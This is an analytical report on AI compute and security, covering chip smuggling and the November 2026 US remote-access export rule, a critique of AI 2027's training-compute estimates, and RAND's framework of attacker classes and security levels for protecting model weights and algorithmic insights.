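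Trade statistics give some idea of how many chips are smuggled into China. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. At about $30,000 per H100e, $3 billion would buy around 100,000 H100e, or 0.5% of the world's stock. Malaysia is only one route, so the total is probably larger.

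The models themselves also contain evidence of restricted chips. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* (November 2026) examined the published weights of Chinese open-weight models. A model's weights start as random numbers that depend partly on the chip that generates them, and traces of these numbers survive training. The investigators searched about 6 trillion combinations of random seeds and chip layouts for ones that reproduced the traces.

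Six models that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group released from April 2026 onwards matched Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States doesn't allow Nvidia to sell to China. Earlier models from the same companies matched the older Hopper generation. The method gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware. This is strong evidence that the companies generated the six models' starting weights on Blackwell chips, and they probably trained the models on them too. The evidence doesn't show where the chips were, and a Chinese company could have trained a model on chips that it legally rented in Malaysia.

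### US export rules in December 2026

Until November 2026, the controls had a large gap because Chinese companies that couldn't import Blackwell chips could rent them in foreign datacentres and use them over the internet. The Institute for Progress estimated that about three-quarters of this rented capacity was in Southeast Asia. One project in Malaysia for ByteDance, TikTok's owner, involved about 36,000 Blackwell chips, or roughly 90,000 H100e.

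A new US rule took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any datacentre in the world that gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). An H100 counts for about 15,800 units, so the limit is about 760 H100s. At 40 per cent utilisation, that many chips would take about two years to repeat the training of GPT-4. The ByteDance project is more than 100 times over the limit.

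The limit counts linked datacentres together, so a provider can't avoid it by splitting one cluster across several connected sites. It also covers foreign customers who train models for Chinese companies. Computing used only for commercial recommender systems is exempt. Renting small amounts of computing from many unconnected providers still appears possible, but this would be more useful for inference than for a large training run.

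The rule also applies to chips already installed abroad. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that datacentres already above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. The US government will review applications case by case, according to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), so the rule could be a near-ban or a formality.

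Before November, exporters already needed licences to ship advanced chips to about 40 countries. The new rule adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for some American-linked companies, and tightens the terms for the United Arab Emirates. It also formally repeals the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences worldwide. The Trump administration had never enforced that rule, but its repeal removes a control on exporting the weights of the most advanced models.

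The new rule may not last. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the government used to advise that renting out computing power fell outside export law, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. It also notes that the government had supported a bill to give itself authority over remote access, which suggests that it thought it lacked that authority. Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry has threatened countermeasures. The public can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027, and the government may still change it.

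### Have the controls slowed China?

Chinese companies rent datacentres abroad on a large scale, and some buyers in China smuggle chips, which suggests that domestic chips are too scarce or not good enough. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said that the November rule "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*.

Chinese developers also use older chips and fewer of them. By the end of 2025, Blackwell chips supplied most of OpenAI's computing power. Almost a year later, Unemployment Labs found that the newest models it could examine from Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun still matched Hopper chips. It estimates that the largest Chinese training runs on Blackwell used 2,000 to 3,000 chips for two to three months. Three thousand Blackwell chips are equivalent to about 7,500 H100s, while Grok 4's training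 in 2025 used the equivalent of 100,000 H100s for a little over three months.

One objection is that the controls have pushed China to become self-sufficient. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) argues that they coincided with faster Chinese chip production and that scarcity probably encouraged Chinese developers to find more efficient methods. The efficiency claim is plausible but hard to test. Chinese production may be growing fast, but it starts from a very low level, and the memory controls hold it back. Huawei's output is less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's.

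China's government has also caused some of the shortage by discouraging companies from buying H200s that the United States had agreed to sell them. Nobody knows how many chips Chinese companies would have bought without controls.

The controls have probably substantially reduced the number of chips available to China, but they haven't stopped Chinese developers from getting the best ones. A company can evidently get 3,000 Blackwell chips, but getting 300,000 would be much harder because a purchase of that size is difficult to hide and few datacentres could supply it. The controls therefore matter more as frontier training runs get larger, though Chinese developers can keep up by other means, such as training on the outputs of American models.

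Dean expected China to keep about 13 per cent of the world's computing power through 2027, assuming enforcement stayed poor. ChinaTalk's estimate of an eighth suggests that he was about right up to the end of 2025. The Institute for Progress forecast that rented capacity would grow to 31 per cent of China's total by the end of 2027, but it did so a month before the new rule. If Washington enforces the rule, China will lose much of its fastest-growing source of computing power, and its share will probably fall below Dean's figure.

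### Europe, the Gulf and the rest of the world to 2031

*Europe 2031* projects that the United States will have a little under 70 per cent of the world's AI datacentre capacity in 2031, China about 15 per cent, Europe a little over 5 per cent and all other countries together about 11 per cent. The shares are in gigawatts. If Chinese chips remained as inefficient relative to American ones as they are now, China's share measured in H100e would be about 6.5 per cent.

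The European figure comes from a list of existing and announced projects, which add up to about 2 GW by the end of 2026 and almost 21 GW by 2031, more than a third of it in France. The forecast assumes that most of the announced projects go ahead. In a more ambitious scenario, Europe's share reaches 15 per cent, taking about nine percentage points from the United States and 1.5 from China. Most of the extra capacity would not open until 2030 or 2031, even if Europe decided on it in 2026. The world total would hardly change, because Europe would be getting chips that would otherwise go elsewhere.

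The Gulf states have some of the largest plans outside the United States and China. The United Arab Emirates has announced 5 GW, and Saudi Arabia has announced three projects totalling 3.5 GW. Together these would be about 2 per cent of the roughly 370 GW projected for 2031, but several times OpenAI's entire capacity in 2025. India, South Korea, Canada and Brazil have announced about 15 GW between them. Projects of several gigawatts are more likely to fail or arrive late in these countries than in the United States or Europe, according to *Europe 2031*.

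The Gulf plans also depend on the American government. Under the November rule, exports of advanced chips to the Emirates need a licence unless every party to the deal is on a list of approved entities, so the government can slow or stop the project there. If a datacentre in the Gulf has American tenants, the host country gains some leverage over them, but the tenants decide which models to train.

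## How is a future training run estimated from a stock of chips?

A forecast of the world's AI chips becomes a forecast of a single training run through one multiplication:

training compute = world stock × developer's share × share used for training × chip speed × utilisation × time

The first three factors give the number of chips working on the run, and the other three convert those chips into operations. Dean applies this calculation to the models in *AI 2027*. Agent-1 is in training from July 2025 to February 2026, when he expects the world to have about 18 million H100e. OpenBrain uses 9 per cent of them, or 1.62 million, and assigns 40 per cent of those, about 650,000, to training Agent-1. At full speed, these chips would perform 6.5e20 operations per second. Eight months is about 21 million seconds, so at 30 per cent utilisation the run uses about 4e27 FLOP, 200 times as much as GPT-4.

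The same calculation gives the other models in the scenario:

| Model | Training period | World stock (millions of H100e) | OpenBrain's share | Share used for training | Chips used for training (H100e) | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-0 | Oct 2024 to May 2025 | 10 | 6% | 40% | 240,000 | 1e27 |
| Agent-1 | Jul 2025 to Feb 2026 | 18 | 9% | 40% | 650,000 | 4e27 |
| Agent-2 | Apr 2026 to Mar 2027 | 38 | 14% | 36% | 1.9 million | 2e28 |
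| Agent-3 | Mar to Aug 2027 | 60 | 16% | 24% | 2.3 million | adds 1e28 |
| Agent-4 | Aug to Dec 2027 | 80 | 18% | 20% | 2.9 million | adds 1e28 |

Rounding exaggerates the growth in Dean's estimates. His totals rise 20-fold from Agent-0 to Agent-2, but multiplying his inputs gives only a 12-fold rise, from 1.5e27 to 1.8e28 FLOP.

Dean expects the company to keep its training compute roughly level in 2027 and use most of its new chips for experiments and for running AI researchers. Security is part of his reason, because training at more sites would mean copying the weights to more places.

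### How the errors multiply

Dean assumes 40 per cent utilisation when he projects the leading company's total compute, but 30 per cent in his table of how the company uses that compute. The 30 per cent figure also fits the training runs. At 40 per cent, Agent-1 would take 5.5e27 FLOP instead of 4e27.

His separate utilisation figures, 35 per cent for pre-training and 20 per cent for post-training, would lower the estimates for the later runs. He expects post-training to take at least 90 per cent of training compute in 2027. If that is a share of chip time, average utilisation would be about 21 per cent, and Agent-3 would add about 8e27 FLOP instead of 1e28.

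Utilisation is only one of the uncertain factors. If OpenAI stands in for OpenBrain, these are rough but plausible ranges for Agent-1:

| Factor | Low | Dean | High | High divided by low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's chips (stock × share) | 1.0 million | 1.62 million | 1.8 million | 1.8 |
| Share used for the run | 15% | 40% | 40% | 2.7 |
| Chip speed (FLOP per second) | 1e15 | 1e15 | 2e15 | 2 |
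| Utilisation | 20% | 30% | 40% | 2 |
| Time | 3 months | 8 months | 8 months | 2.7 |

The table combines the first two factors, the stock of chips and the company's share of it, because their errors largely cancel for past dates. Epoch AI estimates that 12 to 16 million H100e were running at the end of 2025. OpenAI's 1.7 million would be 14 per cent of the lower figure or 11 per cent of the higher one, but the number of chips is the same either way. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's computing power at 386,000 H100e at the end of 2024 and 1.74 million a year later. Assuming steady growth between those dates and on to February 2026, OpenAI had an average of about 1.4 million while Agent-1 was in training. For 2027, a forecaster has to predict the stock and the share separately, and the two errors can add up.

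The lower values for share and time come from GPT-4.5. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained it on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. Dean thinks OpenAI used an average of 250,000 H100s in 2024, so the run would have used 16 to 40 per cent of its chips. Dean's 40 per cent share is therefore possible, but he assumes it lasts eight months, while GPT-4.5 trained for three to five and a half months. The higher chip speed is for calculations with 8-bit numbers.

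Multiplying all the low values gives 2.4e26 FLOP, and multiplying all the high values gives 1.2e28, about 50 times as much. But the factors are unlikely to all be low or all be high. If their errors are independent, they partly cancel, and adding the squares of the logarithms gives a much narrower range of 7e26 to 4e27 FLOP, a factor of about six. Dean's figure is at the top of this range, mainly because he uses the highest plausible values for both the share of chips and the length of the run.

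### How a developer divides its computing power

The share used for training is the weakest factor, because companies publish little about how they use their chips. Dean's estimate for OpenAI in 2024 and his projections for the leading company are:

| Use | 2024 | 2026 | Late 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Generating training data | 20% | 20% | 22% |
| Research experiments | 4% | 6% | 35% |
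| Running AI researchers | 1% | 4% | 6% |
| Serving customers | 33% | 28% | 13% |
| Monitoring AI systems | 2% | 2% | 4% |

Epoch AI's breakdown of OpenAI's 2024 spending gives a very different figure for training. According to press reports, OpenAI spent $3 billion on training compute and $1.8 billion on inference. It also recorded $1 billion for research compute, which was one year's share of a multi-year cost. Epoch AI assumes the cost was spread over two years, making the full amount $2 billion. On that assumption, research and development took $5 billion of the $6.8 billion total, or 74 per cent.

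Epoch then estimated the cost of the final training runs for the models OpenAI released or announced from about the second quarter of 2024 to the first quarter of 2025. GPT-4.5's was probably the most expensive. Using values near the middle of Epoch's ranges, 70,000 H100s running for 120 days at $2 per chip-hour, it would cost about $400 million. All the final runs together cost about $500 million, or 7 per cent of OpenAI's compute spending.

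Dean's figures imply that OpenAI used 65 per cent of its computing power for research and development as a whole, close to Epoch's 74 per cent. The two estimates differ more on how much went into the training runs that produced models, and much of that difference comes from what each counts as training. OpenAI spent $3 billion on training, which was 44 per cent of its compute spending and close to Dean's 40 per cent. That money probably also paid for failed runs, trial runs and unreleased models, which Epoch leaves out.

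Dean's calculation, however, assigns the whole training share to one model, and his own account of 2024 shows that this is too much. The training share that year was 40 per cent of 250,000 H100s, or 100,000 H100s running all year. He supports this figure with four months of pre-training on 100,000 H100s and two and a half months of reinforcement learning on the same number. Together these account for only six and a half months of the twelve.

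Epoch's figure is a share of spending, while the chain uses a share of chip time. The difference matters little here because OpenAI rented its chips by the hour and the chain accounts for utilisation separately. A bigger weakness is that the spending data came from documents OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so the figures for the last quarter were projections.

Later data are less detailed. Epoch AI's estimates of inference's share of OpenAI's compute in 2025 range from 40 per cent to about half. The company's accounts point to a lower share. TechSpot reports that OpenAI spent $19.18 billion on research and development in 2025, including salaries, and that $10.59 billion of this went to Microsoft. If the payments to Microsoft were all for computing, research and development took about two-thirds of the $16 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud computing that year, leaving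 about a third for inference and other uses.

The most recent figures come from Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing in October 2026. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of the year. Serving paying customers took $2.38 billion, or 27 per cent. Tom's Hardware estimates that free use took at most another 7 per cent, which leaves at least 66 per cent for training, research and Anthropic's own use of its models. A year earlier, that share was at least 51 per cent.

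These figures fit Dean's projection for 2026, in which 28 per cent goes to customers and 70 per cent to training and internal work. They don't show how large the final runs are, because Anthropic doesn't separate training from research. The best available guide is Denain and Wu's figures for OpenAI, Z.ai and MiniMax, in which final runs account for 10 to 23 per cent of spending on research compute. If Anthropic is similar, its final runs use about 7 to 15 per cent of its total computing power.

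### How this changes the forecast

Using 7 to 15 per cent for the training share lowers the estimate for Agent-1 from 4e27 FLOP to between 7e26 and 1.5e27, and the estimate for Agent-2 from 2e28 to between 3.5e27 and 7.5e27. At fivefold annual growth, training runs would reach the original figures about seven to thirteen months later. As long as the share stays the same, the largest runs still grow as fast as the company's stock of chips.

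The change matters more for the pace of research in *AI 2027*. Dean expects the share of the leading company's compute used for experiments, training data and AI researchers to rise from 25 per cent in 2024 to 63 per cent in late 2027. Because the company's stock of chips also grows 60-fold in his forecast, the compute for this work grows about 150-fold. In Epoch's breakdown, everything in research and development except final runs already took about 66 per cent of compute in 2024, so it can grow only about as fast as the total, or 60-fold.

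If Epoch is right, OpenAI's progress in 2024 took far more experimental compute than Dean assumed. In that case, the scenario overestimates how much research will speed up when a company moves its chips to experiments, because most of the chips are already used for experiments. Some of Epoch's 66 per cent went on large runs that failed or never led to a release, and a company could still move those chips to smaller experiments. The sources don't show how many chips those runs used.

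### The timing of new hardware

The chain also assumes that computing power grows smoothly and that a company can use all its training chips together. In an online discussion of the forecast, one commentator objected that the largest runs depend on when new chips reach very large sites. The commentator expected the Stargate site in Abilene to have up to 500,000 Blackwell chips in 2026, equal to 1.25 million H100e. Running for three months at 40 per cent utilisation, these could train a model with about 4e27 FLOP. That is as much as Agent-1, which finishes training in February 2026 in the scenario.

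The next big step would come with Rubin, but the commentator thought that developers would probably not begin training on it until 2027, possibly the second half. Until then, runs could not grow much beyond what Blackwell sites allowed. This gave an upper limit of 1e28 FLOP in late 2026, if one company had 2 GW of Blackwell chips, and a likely maximum of 1e28 to 4e28 FLOP in late 2027. Companies also had a reason to limit their purchases of the first Rubin chips, because Nvidia planned to release Rubin Ultra, with twice as many processor dies per chip, about a year later.

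Dean largely agreed. He said his forecast already had Rubin coming into use in early 2027, and an early version of Agent-2 at 1e28 FLOP in late 2026. He had not known about the plans for Rubin Ultra, but said that by then the scenario's rapid AI progress would create urgent demand for experiments and for chips to run AI researchers, giving companies a reason not to wait to buy.

The commentator's highest estimates are close to Dean's projections for Agent-2 and Agent-4, so the two disagree mainly about the months in between. Events in 2026 support the commentator's objection. Nvidia had only just begun shipping Rubin by mid-year, and Abilene was probably late in reaching a gigawatt. Agent-2 would also need an average of 1.9 million H100e for a year, more than the 1.5 million at Colossus 2, the largest known site. Dean thinks developers may spread their largest runs over two or three datacentres.

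### Comparing the projections with known runs

No public estimate of an actual run reaches Dean's projections. Grok 4, the largest known run, took about 5e26 FLOP, half of Agent-0's total and an eighth of Agent-1's. Outside guesses for the largest runs of 2026 are about 1.3e27 FLOP, a third of Agent-1's total.

Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own scenario's compute forecasts and concluded in early 2026 that compute growth was mostly on pace, with the possible exception of the largest training run. Their best guess, with "extremely wide" uncertainty, was that no run had used more compute than GPT-4.5. Seven of the 15 quantitative predictions they graded were about compute. They averaged the predictions by category so that these seven would not dominate the result, which gave the headline figure of 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. A simple average of all 15 gives 75 per cent.

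Another review, *Checking in on AI-2027*, found the forecast for Agent-0 increasingly plausible and mentioned signs that OpenAI was developing a more capable model. But more capable models don't necessarily take more compute to train. For example, GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 with a smaller training run.

A shortage of chips explains a small part of the gap. Dean put the leading company's stock at 600,000 H100e during Agent-0's training. Epoch AI's figures imply that OpenAI had an average of about 460,000 in those months, a quarter fewer. For Agent-1, the shortfall is about a seventh. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that a run of 1e27 FLOP would have used about half of OpenAI's chips for three months, which he said "would be pretty irresponsible". OpenAI also needed those chips to serve its users and run experiments. Training Agent-0 uses almost as large a share of the leading company's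 chips for eight months.

Most of the gap probably comes from how companies use their chips. With OpenAI's estimated average of 1.4 million H100e and a training share of 7 to 15 per cent, the calculation gives between 6e26 and 1.3e27 FLOP for Agent-1. The public estimates are close to this range, so the forecast can be wrong about the largest run but nearly right about the number of chips. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the 7 per cent comes partly from GPT-4.5's estimated cost.

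The boundaries of a training run are also unclear. Epoch AI notes that a developer can use a large model to generate training data for a smaller one, and asks whether the smaller model's total should include the compute that trained the larger one. Lifland and Kokotajlo write that GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 are probably continuations of the same base model. Counting all the compute that contributed to a model would bring the actual totals closer to Dean's, because he assigns a company's whole training budget to its current model.

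Developers may also have trained larger models without disclosing them. By the end of 2025, OpenAI had enough chips to train a model with well over 1e27 FLOP in a few months. The way companies divide their chips can explain the gap in 2025 without a hidden run, but secrecy makes it unclear whether there are hidden runs in 2026.

Deliberate delays could put actual runs further behind the projections. OpenAI paused some of its training in 2026, and Anthropic disclosed in its IPO filing that it had delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026).

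## How is the security of model weights measured?

No unit measures how well a company protects its models in the way that a chip count measures its hardware. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) measures protection by the strongest attacker that a company could probably stop. The most powerful attackers on this scale have a million times the budget of the weakest, so calling a model "secure" means little without saying which attackers it is secure against. RAND built the scale from published accounts of past attacks and interviews with 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies and 6 government security specialists.

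### Five classes of attacker

RAND calls its attacker classes operational capacities and numbers them OC1 to OC5:

| Class | Typical attacker | Team | Time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateurs | One person with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 |
| OC2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One capable person | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| OC3 | Criminal groups, industrial spies and insiders | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million |
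| OC4 | Leading state agencies, in a standard operation | 100 people from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million |
| OC5 | The most capable states, in a top-priority operation | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion |

The classes describe operations, not organisations, so the same intelligence service could run an OC4 operation against one company and an OC5 operation against another. RAND estimates that the top states can carry out more than 100 OC4 operations a year but only a handful of OC5 operations.

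Each budget covers a single operation and leaves out whatever the attacker has already built. A state may have spent decades tapping communications and collecting software flaws that nobody else knows about, and it can reuse those capabilities at little extra cost. RAND therefore warns against judging a defence by the market price of the tools needed to break it.

OC3 also includes insiders, such as a senior researcher who has almost no budget but already has access to the weights. RAND puts insiders and criminal groups in one class because stopping either takes about the same investment, although the defences only partly overlap. A company that could stop a criminal group but not a disgruntled employee has therefore not reached level 3.

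RAND lists 38 ways an attacker could get closer to the weights and sorts them into nine categories. Four categories concern ordinary computer security: running unauthorised code, misusing passwords and other credentials, undermining the system that controls access, and bypassing the main defences, for example through a forgotten copy of the weights. The other five are attacks specific to AI systems, access to isolated networks and private communications, physical entry, attacks through suppliers, and the recruitment or coercion of people. Attackers have used the vast majority of the 38 against real organisations.

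The experts rated each method for each class of attacker, from 1 (at most a 20 per cent chance of success) to 5 (more than 80 per cent). They assumed the target was an average technology company with only basic protection. Bribing or persuading an employee scored 1 for OC1 and OC2, 4 for OC3 and OC4, and 5 for OC5. Placing an agent among a company's job candidates scored 1 for OC1 to OC3, 3 for OC4 and 5 for OC5.

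Each score covers one step towards the weights, and a complete theft may take several steps. Eight attack methods scored 1 for all three lower classes of attacker but higher for states. A company that has prepared only for criminals may have no defence against those eight.

### What each security level adds

Each security level, from SL1 to SL5, matches an attacker class. A company at SL3, for example, can probably stop an OC3 attacker. RAND also gives a benchmark for each level, a list of the minimum protections its experts thought a company would need. Each benchmark includes everything in the ones below it.

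At SL1, a company mostly uses what modern devices and cloud services already provide, such as encryption, two-step login and regular software updates. At SL2, it applies standard good practice everywhere, because a professional hacker will look for any place it missed. It keeps the weights on servers and off laptops, tracks copies, and has outside specialists test its defences. SL2 doesn't cover insiders, which RAND considers one of the biggest remaining risks at that level.

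At SL3, even authorised staff can no longer simply open the file of weights. They use software that lets them run or train the model but makes copying it difficult, or they work on an isolated network. RAND suggests allowing at most 100 people to run their own code on the weights with limits on the output, 50 to work with them directly on an isolated network, and 20 to make copies. The company also screens its staff, and at least two people approve any change to sensitive code. Its security team has at least two dozen people or 5 per cent of the workforce, whichever is larger.

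At SL4, the company builds its most important protections into specialised hardware instead of relying on software and general-purpose hardware. It keeps the weights on physically separate systems and bans phones and laptops nearby. It also uses confidential computing, in which a protected part of the chip decrypts the weights and releases only the model's answers. The experts overwhelmingly agreed that this technology was important, but RAND judged in mid-2024 that it was not yet ready for production use.

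At SL5, the company keeps all copies of the weights, except those that serve customers, on a network with no outside connection. Nobody works on this system alone. For the copies that serve customers, RAND proposes a tamper-proof device that can run and fine-tune the model but can't output its weights. The organisations that issue the internet's most important security certificates protect their secret keys in a similar way. RAND knew of no such device for AI models.

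The number of independent layers of defence rises from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Each layer should hold even if all the others fail, because a state may be able to exploit several undisclosed software flaws at once.

RAND says that some of the work for the higher levels may take years, but it doesn't estimate how many years SL4 or SL5 would take. It suspects that standard cloud services can't provide enough isolation for SL4. It calls SL5 "currently not possible" and expects that companies will need help from national security agencies to reach it. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* estimates that SL5 could take five years of research and development.

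The experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 should contain but disagreed more at each higher level. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. They also disagreed about whether a company has to reduce the number of people who can access the weights to the low tens. The SL4 and SL5 benchmarks are therefore compromises between very different views and deserve less confidence than the lower ones.

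### Why file size matters

Dean expects a frontier model at the end of 2026 to take up 8 terabytes. Copying it over two months, or about 5.3 million seconds, requires a speed of 1.5 megabytes per second, which is slower than many home internet connections.

The answers a company sends to its customers can take more bandwidth than a theft of its weights at 1.5 megabytes per second. OpenAI reported in early 2024 that it was generating 100 billion words a day. At about six bytes a word, that is 600 gigabytes a day, or about 7 megabytes per second. The theft would raise this total by only about a fifth, so the company has to control what leaves each system that holds the weights, as well as watch the total.

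RAND makes such limits a central defence from SL3 upwards. One option at SL3 is to let researchers run their own code on the weights in an environment whose total output stays below about 1 per cent of the file's size per year. At SL4, a limit of about 5 per cent per year applies to all continuous connections out of the protected system. The hardware enforces this limit, for example with cables that can carry only a little data, so an attacker who takes over the software can't switch it off.

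For an 8-terabyte model, 5 per cent a year is 400 gigabytes, or about 13 kilobytes per second. Copying the whole file at that rate would take 20 years, but a thief may not need all of it. Models still work fairly well when each weight is stored in only four bits, and if a model uses only some of its parameters at a time, part of it may be useful by itself. RAND therefore advises companies to treat the file as at least ten times smaller than it is. A file one-tenth the size would take two years to copy, which is still 12 times as long as two months.

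Such limits can easily become too generous, because the number of accounts matters as much as the limit on each one. One of RAND's examples would let each approved researcher take out 1 gigabyte a month, with perhaps 50 accounts in total. A single account would need 83 years to copy a one-terabyte model, but all 50 together would need only 20 months, or two months if the useful part is a tenth of the file.

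The experts argued heatedly about output limits. Some considered them extremely useful and nearly harmless to legitimate work, while others thought they were ineffective and very disruptive. The disruption depends largely on how much of the service shares each limit. A limit of 13 kilobytes per second would hardly affect a single server, but a large datacentre sharing one such limit could serve only a small fraction of its customers. At that rate, one protected system could send out about 180 million words a day, so OpenAI would have needed about 550 such systems for its 2024 traffic, each with its own copy of the weights to guard.

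For the isolated network at SL5, RAND suggests that no more than 50 gigabytes should leave each month by any route. For a one-terabyte model, this limit is looser than SL4's 5 per cent a year, since it would allow a full copy to leave in 20 months. SL5's added protection comes mainly from having several people review and approve every transfer.

Limits on network traffic don't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a drive, so the higher levels also include guards, searches and bans on devices. The traffic limits also depend on models being large, and RAND notes that they may stop working if much smaller models become dangerous enough to need protection.

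### How AI 2027 adapts the levels

According to RAND, a company at a given security level can "likely" stop the matching attacker, but for SL5 RAND says only that someone could plausibly claim this. In Dean's more exact definition for *AI 2027*, a company reaches a weights security level (WSL) if it has a 95 per cent chance of stopping the matching attacker from stealing its frontier model within two months. A time limit makes sense because a frontier model loses some of its value as newer ones appear.

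The deadline also makes the security level depend on file size. A thief with the same connection needs twice as long to steal a file twice as large, so a company could gain a level without improving its defences. It could also lose a level without weakening them if its models shrink, as they do in the scenario in the second half of 2027.

Dean's appendix lists how fast an attacker would have to copy the weights at each date, but several of the rates don't match his two-month definition:

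| Date | File size (TB) | Rate needed to copy it in two months (TB per month) | Rate Dean lists (TB per month) |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 1 or 2 | 0.5 or 1 | 0.5 |
| December 2025 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| December 2026 | 8 | 4 | 2.5 |
| April 2027 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| August 2027 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| December 2027 | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

At the listed rates, a thief would need four months to copy the December 2025 model and a little over three months to copy the December 2026 model. The December 2024 rate fits only the version of the table that lists a one-terabyte file. These errors probably have little effect on the levels in the forecast, because Dean bases those mainly on companies' incentives and the difficulty of stopping insiders.

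The 95 per cent requirement is much stricter than the threshold behind RAND's benchmarks. When RAND decided which protections belong at each level, it generally treated an attack as infeasible if the attack's chance of success was at most 20 per cent. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since RAND's covers a single step against a poorly protected company. But RAND's method doesn't show that a company with all the SL4 protections would stop an OC4 attacker 95 per cent of the time.

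Dean also gives some levels as decimals, such as 2.7. Decimals are useful for showing gradual progress, and RAND describes its own classes as points on a continuum. But neither Dean nor RAND defines an attacker between OC2 and OC3, so the decimal is only Dean's impression of how close a company is to the next level.

### Why ideas are harder to guard than weights

Dean's second scale, the secrets security level (SSL), covers algorithmic insights. He imagines ranking a company's sensitive information from the past month by usefulness and taking the top 10 kilobytes. The company reaches a level if it has a 95 per cent chance of keeping the attacker matched to that level from getting more than 1 kilobyte of those 10.

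Limits on outgoing data don't protect secrets that fit in one kilobyte, which is about 170 words. An employee could memorise that much and repeat it to someone else. Dean says the bandwidth needed to steal secrets is about a million times lower than for weights, but the figures he compares, 1 kilobyte and 2 terabytes a month, differ by a factor of two billion.

The definition is harder to apply than the one for weights. Everyone can agree on which file holds the weights, but researchers may not know for months which of their recent ideas was the most useful. Two people ranking the same month's work could choose different 10 kilobytes and disagree about whether a leak mattered.

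RAND's July 2026 report on algorithmic insights is qualitative and doesn't estimate how much damage a particular leak would do. It covers methods that developers use before and during training, after training, or when running the finished model. RAND consulted 20 experts, ten of them at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, and identified 44 ways an insight could reach an attacker.

The same training method may exist in code, documents, messages and people's memories, and each needs a different defence. Many employees also need to know the method to do their jobs. Outsiders can work out some insights from how a product behaves.

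An important idea can be simple enough to leak through an overheard phone call. RAND's example is the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The experts considered leaks through people and careless procedures highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs.

RAND's five insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5) use the same attacker classes as the levels for weights. They rely mainly on compartmentalisation, dividing information so that few people and systems hold a complete insight. RAND describes ISL1 and ISL2 as mostly ordinary good practice. At ISL3, a company formally classifies its information, separates parts of its network, checks its suppliers and runs a programme to detect insider threats. At ISL4 and ISL5, researchers may have to work in isolated buildings, go through intensive vetting, and accept limits on travel, remote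 work and whom they talk to.

These restrictions would probably slow research more than protecting weights does, because they limit the conversations that produce new ideas. The report suggests that a company might reasonably protect its weights at level 4 and its insights only at level 2. The reverse would make less sense, because stolen weights can reveal some of the methods that produced them. RAND therefore treats suitable protection for the weights as a requirement for protecting insights.

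### Can anyone test a company's level?

A security level is a claim about what would happen in an attack, but an auditor can check only which protections a company has. Parts of RAND's benchmarks refer to US government rules. For example, SL3 refers to rules for contractors with sensitive unclassified data, SL4 to rules for high-security cloud services, and SL5 to rules for top secret information. A company could follow all of these rules and still have its weights stolen in an attack that the rules weren't designed to stop.

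Security also can't be measured by adding up the protections in place. Excellent software security doesn't make up for an unguarded door, and one badly protected copy of the weights can make the measures protecting the other copies useless. A company could have nine-tenths of the SL4 measures and still lose its weights to an OC3 attacker who finds a gap.

Nobody can directly observe a 95 per cent success rate. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a defence works at least 95 per cent of the time, a company would have to show that it stopped all of 59 independent attacks. Staging these would cost up to $59 million at OC3 budgets and $59 billion at OC5 budgets. Companies can hire skilled teams to simulate weaker attackers, but at the top level the 95 per cent figure can only be an expert judgement.

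Real attacks provide little evidence of how secure model weights are, because they may go unnoticed or never become public. Most advanced intrusions go undiscovered for years, and national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the major state operations they knew of had never become public. A company that has never detected a theft of its weights may therefore have either good security or poor detection.

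Even a company that really does stop each attempt with 95 per cent probability faces considerable risk if attackers keep trying. With one independent attempt every two months, it would have about a 26 per cent chance of losing its weights within a year. Ten attempts would raise this to 40 per cent. Attempts by the same attacker aren't independent, since the attacker learns from failures and the company may fix the weaknesses it finds. Still, a company that has reached WSL4 by Dean's definition could easily lose a model to one of the many OC4 operations that states run each year.

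It is also unclear when Dean's two months begin. OC5 operations take years, most of which would go into preparation. If the two months cover the whole operation, the definition excludes the patient attackers that SL5 is meant to stop. If they cover only the copying, an attacker could spend three years preparing and then two months copying the weights.

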